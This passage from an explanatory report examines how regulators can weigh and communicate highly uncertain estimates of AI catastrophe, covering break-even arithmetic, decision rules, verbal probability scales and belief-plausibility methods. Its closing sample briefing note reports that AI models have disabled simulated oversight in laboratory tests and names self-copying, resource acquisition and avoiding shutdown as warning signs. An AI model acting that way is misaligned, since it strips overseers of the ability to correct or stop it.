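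The rule also assumes that officials can identify the worst case. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible AI catastrophes. If they are right, a government that prepares for the worst one on its list may be unprepared for a worse one that it missed.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If the possible loss is large enough, a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense. At $8 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $64,000 trillion. A measure that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of this happening would break even at a yearly probability of one in 16 million. One that costs $2 trillion a year and has the same effect would break even at one in 16,000. Nobody can show that the chance of extinction by AI is lower than that, so the argument could support nearly any restriction, and it could equally support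 spending the money on an imaginary threat.

One reply is that forecasters do not give tiny probabilities for AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%, and people buy insurance and regulators set safety rules for much smaller risks. But this reply works only if the 0.3% can be trusted, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust it. If a probability has no sound basis, making it larger does not make it a better reason to act. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic helps here, because officials can ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to the disaster instead of arguing about the final figure.

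A restriction on AI also has a tiny chance of leading to catastrophe. It might delay a treatment that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, or leave the most capable systems to less careful developers. If advocates of a rule can count a one-in-16-million chance that it prevents extinction, opponents can count an equally speculative chance that the rule causes extinction. These chances cancel out unless one side has better evidence.

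The $64,000 trillion figure is itself doubtful. Economists derive the value of a life from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and never meant it to apply to everyone dying at once. The total is roughly 500 times what the world produces in a year, so no government could spend in proportion to it. This doesn't make extinction less serious, but regulators have to set the budget some other way than by multiplying lives by a dollar value.

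Governments could treat the spending as an insurance premium. Farber describes several versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophes that Sunstein has proposed. The mildest only requires officials to consider unlikely catastrophes. A stronger one adds a margin of safety, whose size depends on its cost, and the strongest tries to eliminate the worst case. With a margin of safety, a government might buy the $2 billion measure at a risk of 0.2%, paying twice the expected benefit for protection against ruin. The economist William Nordhaus suggests such a premium for climate change but, as Farber notes, admits that its proper size is hard to work out.

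### How much does each decision need to know?

A regulator can sometimes rank safeguards even when risk estimates differ widely, but may not be able to tell whether any of them is worth its cost. Suppose two safeguards each cost $1 billion a year, and one removes 40% of a risk while the other removes 20%. If the possible loss is $1 trillion and the yearly risk is 0.01%, the first prevents $40 million in expected losses a year and the second prevents $20 million. If the yearly risk is 5%, they prevent $20 billion and $10 billion. The first safeguard is better at every estimate, so experts who disagree five-hundredfold about the risk can still agree on the ranking. They may not agree on whether to adopt either safeguard, because both are worth $1 billion a year at 5% and neither is at 0.01%.

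The advantage disappears when the safeguards protect against different dangers. If the first works only against cyberattacks and the second only against biological attacks, the first is better only if expected cyber losses exceed half of expected biological losses. Experts then need to agree roughly on the ratio between the two risks.

An official choosing what to study next needs to know which uncertainty could change the policy decision. In the original example, with equal weight on each tenfold step from 0.01% to 5%, learning the true risk would be worth up to about $0.9 billion a year, because the government could drop the measure whenever the risk was below 0.4%. A study that narrowed the range from 1–5% to 2–3% would not help with this decision, because both ranges are entirely above 0.4%. If the experts already agreed that the risk was above 1%, the money would be better spent on finding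 out whether the measure works.

Certifying that a system is safe is much harder, because the regulator needs a defensible upper bound on the risk. An estimate of 0.01% can't provide one if another credible estimate is 5%, and neither can a model that may leave out important scenarios.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want AI regulators to do the same, but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about how current models will behave. They call for research into systems whose safety can be proved. In the meantime, developers can sometimes cap the harm by restricting what a system can access. If a bank's software stops an AI agent from transferring more than $10,000 a day, the agent can't lose more than $3.65 million a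 year through transfers, however often it makes mistakes. The regulator then has to check the transfer limit, which is much easier than predicting the agent's behaviour.

### Measures that pay at every estimate

Officials often look for measures that are worthwhile whichever expert is right. With estimates as low as 0.01% a year, few measures can be justified by the reduction in catastrophe risk alone. At that probability, the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster is $100 million a year, so a measure that removes a tenth of the risk must cost less than $10 million a year.

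More expensive measures can qualify if they have other benefits. The $2 billion measure would be worth its cost at every estimate in the range if it also prevented $1.95 billion a year in ordinary losses, for example by fixing software flaws that criminals already exploit. Experts can estimate ordinary losses far better than catastrophic ones, so a regulator should look for these benefits first.

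Critics object that the price of such measures omits many of their drawbacks. Monitoring how people use AI can invade their privacy, and screening orders for synthetic DNA can delay legitimate research. Rules that large companies can easily afford may drive out small ones. If the $2 billion measure also delayed $10 billion a year in benefits from AI, its total cost would be $12 billion, and it would break even at a risk of 2.4% instead of 0.4%. If the lost benefits could be anywhere from nothing to $30 billion, the greatest regret from adopting the measure would be about $32 billion, compared with $23 billion from doing nothing, so a regulator using the regret rule would reject it.

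Past mistakes give this objection some support. Sunstein notes that Gardiner applied the worst-case rule to genetically modified crops, and that the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power in 1983. Both examples now look badly out of date. The rule drew attention to the harm the technologies might do and away from what people would lose without them, such as cheap food for the very poor.

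A regulator should ask for the same quality of evidence for speculative lost benefits as for speculative harms. The size of the lost benefits depends partly on how the measure is designed. A rule that applies only to the few most capable systems and expires after two years unless the government renews it would sacrifice fewer benefits than a permanent rule for every developer.

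## How should uncertain estimates be explained to non-specialists?

Officials usually read a summary of a risk model or survey rather than the original, and the person writing the summary has to choose whether to present the estimates in words, numbers or both. Psychologists have tested these choices mainly on members of the public, using climate forecasts and economic statistics, so their results are only a rough guide to how regulators will interpret estimates of AI risk.

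### What does "very unlikely" mean to a reader?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives fixed meanings to seven expressions. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the expressions as defined. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered, and asked what probability the panel had meant.

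One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's own numerical range beside each expression, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reader took "very likely" to mean 86%. Readers interpreted the low expressions much less accurately, with a median of 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Overall, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. Access to the table helped only a little, probably because readers had to interrupt their reading to use it. Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the definitions to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

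The wording of the sentences may have caused some of these errors. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

Readers tended to interpret every expression of probability as closer to 50% than intended. This makes climate change look less certain than scientists think it is, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change describes many of its main findings as "very likely". With a low estimate of AI catastrophe, the same error would make the risk look larger. If a forecaster uses "very unlikely" to mean 2% and an official reads it as 33%, the official overestimates the risk about 16-fold.

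*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's expressions of probability as closer to 50% than intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing numbers beside the words doubled how often people read the most extreme expressions correctly.

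Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only about 40% of people gave answers that matched the definitions, even with the numbers in front of them. Budescu told the writers that some participants may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their answers. Officials with firm views about AI could easily do the same.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its expressions to fit everyday usage. Researchers derived new ranges from how Americans use the words, then tested them against British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, while 26% fitted the IPCC's. Redefining the expressions would help less with AI risk. The IPCC's range for "very unlikely" already includes both 0.01% and 9%, and a range that fits the everyday meaning would be wider.

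Readers can also disagree about what event an estimate refers to. Budescu and colleagues found that people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold temperatures than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. They recommend defining the event precisely before giving it a probability. Estimates for "AI catastrophe" need such a definition because some surveys use the term for $100 billion in losses and others for the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

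### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some officials leave out ranges because they fear losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested this fear. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a vague caveat that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

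| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the caveat clearly reduced trust in both the number and its source. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

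The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". People who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the others did.

People also reacted to uncertainty in much the same way in an experiment on a divisive subject, migration to Britain. Those who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less than others did, but adding a range or a caveat affected both groups similarly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the research to Covid-19 in an international survey of 10,519 people. In this survey, a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number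 but did not affect trust in its source.

The exact format may matter. When van der Bles and colleagues compared eight versions of a news story, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not measurably reduce trust in the number. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" or giving the range without a central figure did reduce trust. In the migration experiment, however, the "±" version caused no clear loss of trust, so this is only weak evidence for one format over another. When the story added only the word "estimated", readers did not notice any uncertainty.

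These results should reassure a regulator who wants to publish a range, but people may notice that there is a range without taking in how wide it is. In another of the experiments, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, and this hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. If an AI risk estimate runs from 0.1% to 10%, the summary should state that the top is a hundred times the bottom.

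Most of the experiments also concerned quantities that statisticians can measure. Readers may react differently to a forecast of something that has never happened, especially if its range spans several orders of magnitude. A loss of trust can also be a good result, because a reader who trusts a poorly supported estimate less after seeing its range has understood it better.

### Is "1 in 50" clearer than "2%"?

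Some calculations are much easier with counts than with percentages. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to an AI model is dangerous, and a filter flags 90% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are dangerous, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 90 of the 2,088 flagged requests, or about 4%, are dangerous, though many people would guess from the rates alone that most are.

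In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people similar problems, many of them about medical tests. About 46% of the answers were correct when the problems used counts, compared with 16% when they used percentages.

Stating a risk as a frequency can make it seem more alarming than the equivalent percentage, even to trained professionals. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. 41% refused when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The phrase "20 of every 100" probably makes people picture the violent patients.

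Writers can make an estimate easier to understand by giving it as both a percentage and a frequency, such as "2%, or 1 in 50". When comparing risks, they should use the same denominator, because "20 in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000" is easier to compare than "1 in 50 against 1 in 1,000". For a catastrophe that can happen only once, they should also say that the figure is a judgement, because "1 in 50" could otherwise suggest that someone had counted fifty cases.

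### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

An expert may call an event unlikely because many good studies support that judgement, or because there is almost no evidence either way. The IPCC therefore rates confidence on a separate scale from likelihood. Its authors judge how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high".

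Separating likelihood from confidence is valuable, but readers can confuse the two scales. "Low confidence that AI will cause a disaster" sounds like good news, although it may only mean that nobody knows. The IPCC normally gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has high confidence, so under that practice regulators would get no probability for an AI catastrophe. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, an article about the panel's approach, predicted that the conventions would survive because the IPCC had invested so much in them.

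British intelligence analysts have a similar pair of scales. Defence Intelligence developed the first version of their "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, according to the UK Government, and has used it in public updates on the war in Ukraine. The current version, in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), has seven terms:

- remote chance: up to about 5%
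- highly unlikely: about 10% to 20%
- unlikely: about 25% to 35%
- realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50%
- likely or probable: about 55% to 75%
- highly likely: about 80% to 90%
- almost certain: about 95% or more

Analysts use these terms instead of numbers so that readers do not take a judgement as more precise than it is. They also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. In a short statement, they explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. That statement is probably the most useful part for a regulator, because it can lead directly to a request for a test or study.

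Both systems work poorly for the low probabilities common in forecasts of AI catastrophe. The table applies the systems' terms to estimates from the surveys and dashboard described earlier.

| Estimate | IPCC term | UK intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (extinction by 2030, superforecasters in 2022) | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance |
| 0.3% (a tenth of humanity dies by 2030, expert panel in 2026) | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance |
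| 2% (the same event by 2050, expert panel in 2026) | Very unlikely | Remote chance |
| 7.5% (the same event by 2050, GPT-6 Astra) | Very unlikely | None |
| 62% (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, expert panel in 2026) | About as likely as not | Likely or probable |

The British yardstick uses the same term for estimates that differ 20,000-fold. It also has gaps between its bands. These may prevent pointless arguments over borderline cases, but an analyst would have to round an estimate of 7.5% either down to "remote chance" or up to "highly unlikely".

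The same word can also mean different things to different agencies. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World, notes that the US National Weather Service has used "likely" for probabilities of 80% to 100%. A 70% chance is therefore "likely" to the IPCC and British intelligence, but not to American weather forecasters. AI regulators share documents across borders, so they would be safer always giving the number.

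### How does the International AI Safety Report express uncertainty?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for governments, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its discussions of future AI progress and loss of control rely mainly on ordinary language. It describes an outcome as "plausible" or notes that experts "disagree", without tying these words to a range of probabilities. Jackson and colleagues find this common in work on catastrophic AI risks, where authors usually convey uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios.

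For AI progress up to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios developed with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and give none a probability. This stops readers from preparing for only one future, and it honestly reflects the experts' disagreement about which was most likely. But an official with a limited budget needs to know whether acceleration has a 5% or a 50% chance. The first scenario, in which AI's abilities hardly change after 2025, was also soon out of date, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

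The authors write that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. Listing these questions is more informative than giving an average, because an official can look for evidence on each one. However, "experts disagree" could describe an even split or a lone dissenter, and estimates that differ twofold or 250-fold.

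The review includes some numbers, mostly about AI progress. For example, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI research would soon compress six years of progress into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. Experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2030.

A section on evidence gaps follows each topic. For loss of control, the gaps include detailed models of how it could happen and agreement on when AI would be dangerous enough to require safeguards. These sections serve much the same purpose as the British confidence statements, but they don't include a rating that would let an official compare topics.

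### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes putting numbers on the strength of the evidence on each side. For the die described earlier, with one star, two blanks and three hidden faces, the evidence for a star, the evidence against it and the ignorance add up to one:

[1/6, 2/6, 3/6]

"Belief" is the evidence for a star, 1/6. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against a star, or 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The gap between the two, 3/6, is the ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn sets the ignorance aside and divides the evidence for a star by all the evidence: 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

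Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have very different evidence in mind:

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The second expert can rule out very little, so a regulator who hears from them should probably fund research. That research would be a waste of money if the first expert were right.

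Two people can also see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%, while a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%, because they disagree about the evidence against one. Lohn uses this example to show that such a disagreement could in principle explain the 250-fold gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. But the researchers did not ask participants for these numbers, and the reasons participants gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

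The formula for converting evidence into a probability is open to question. If an expert has a trace of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two sides would give about 50%, and would also raise the second expert's 25% to about 50%. When ignorance is large, the probability depends mostly on which method is used. This supports Lohn's complaint about single probabilities, but it also makes any conversion between the two systems unreliable.

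### What if the experts conflict?

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and the rest of each answer is ignorance. Combining them as independent sources gives a Belief of 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%, which is higher than either expert's own figure. The Plausibility is 100% because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

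Now suppose that the rest of each answer is evidence against. The two experts conflict whenever the evidence of one points to a catastrophe and that of the other points away from it:

(0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

They agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight on which they conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 4%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

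The same two opening figures can therefore produce a Belief of 3%, 4% or 32%. The differences are smaller when an analyst gives the experts little weight. If the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable and the rest of their answers as evidence against the claim, Belief is about 8% and Plausibility is just under 60% under either rule.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so combining their opinions with the rule makes it 100% certain.

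Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so counting each expert's opinion as new evidence would exaggerate what they know. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for such cases, which works roughly like an average. It gives the two experts with 30% reliability a combined Belief of about 5%, between their individual figures of 4.5% and 6%.

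Lohn accepts that the choice of rule is a serious shortcoming, and that officials should be as sceptical of Belief and Plausibility figures as of probabilities. Forecasters have practised estimating probabilities and checking them against events, but have much less experience with Belief and Plausibility. The terms could also mislead the public. A headline saying that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" would terrify people, although the figure means only that there is hardly any evidence against it.

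The two numbers may not help much with a decision either. With the second expert's numbers, a possible loss of $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $1 billion using Belief and $997 billion using Plausibility. A regulator deciding whether to spend $2 billion would still need one of the decision rules for widely differing estimates.

The simplest part of the proposal, asking experts about the evidence on each side, avoids most of these problems. Experts can answer in plain sentences, without any combination rule, and their answers show an official what to investigate.

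### A briefing note for the 2% estimate

An official might read that there is "a 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050", with no source, range or definition of a catastrophe. The figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey.

A note for non-specialists should give the number and its range together and identify the assumption that matters most. Under the UK Government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, British intelligence analysts separate judgements based on information from those that depend only on assumptions, and consider what follows if an assumption is wrong.

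The note should also avoid technical terms. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* found that technical knowledge of AI varied greatly among senior decision-makers. They were more willing to trust findings produced with AI when other sources supported them, which is a good reason to show forecasts by AI models next to forecasts by people.

> AI experts estimate a 2% chance, or 1 in 50, that by 2050 AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. This is the median answer from a Forecasting Research Institute survey in May and June 2026, and it is a judgement, not a measurement. The experts' median was 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. For nearly the same event, skilled general forecasters gave 0.7% in 2022, and four AI models gave 6% in September 2026. Individual answers vary more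 widely than these medians. The evidence is weak because nothing comparable has happened and no detailed model covers all the ways it could. AI has progressed faster than expected, and AI models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, but nobody has shown that AI can complete all the steps to such a disaster, and early accidents may lead governments to act. The estimate excludes a permanent loss of control without mass deaths. It also excludes smaller disasters, which the experts consider far more likely; they gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. It does not show how much any particular law would reduce the risk. The main assumption is the speed of AI progress, and clear signs of rapid progress would justify using 5% instead of 2%. Independent tests showing that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and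 avoid being shut down would also raise the estimate, while reliable evidence that safeguards stop such behaviour outside the laboratory would lower it.

People tend to drop caveats when they repeat a number, so the official also needs a one-sentence version that includes them: "In a 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, or 1% to 5% depending on how fast AI progresses, but the evidence is weak."
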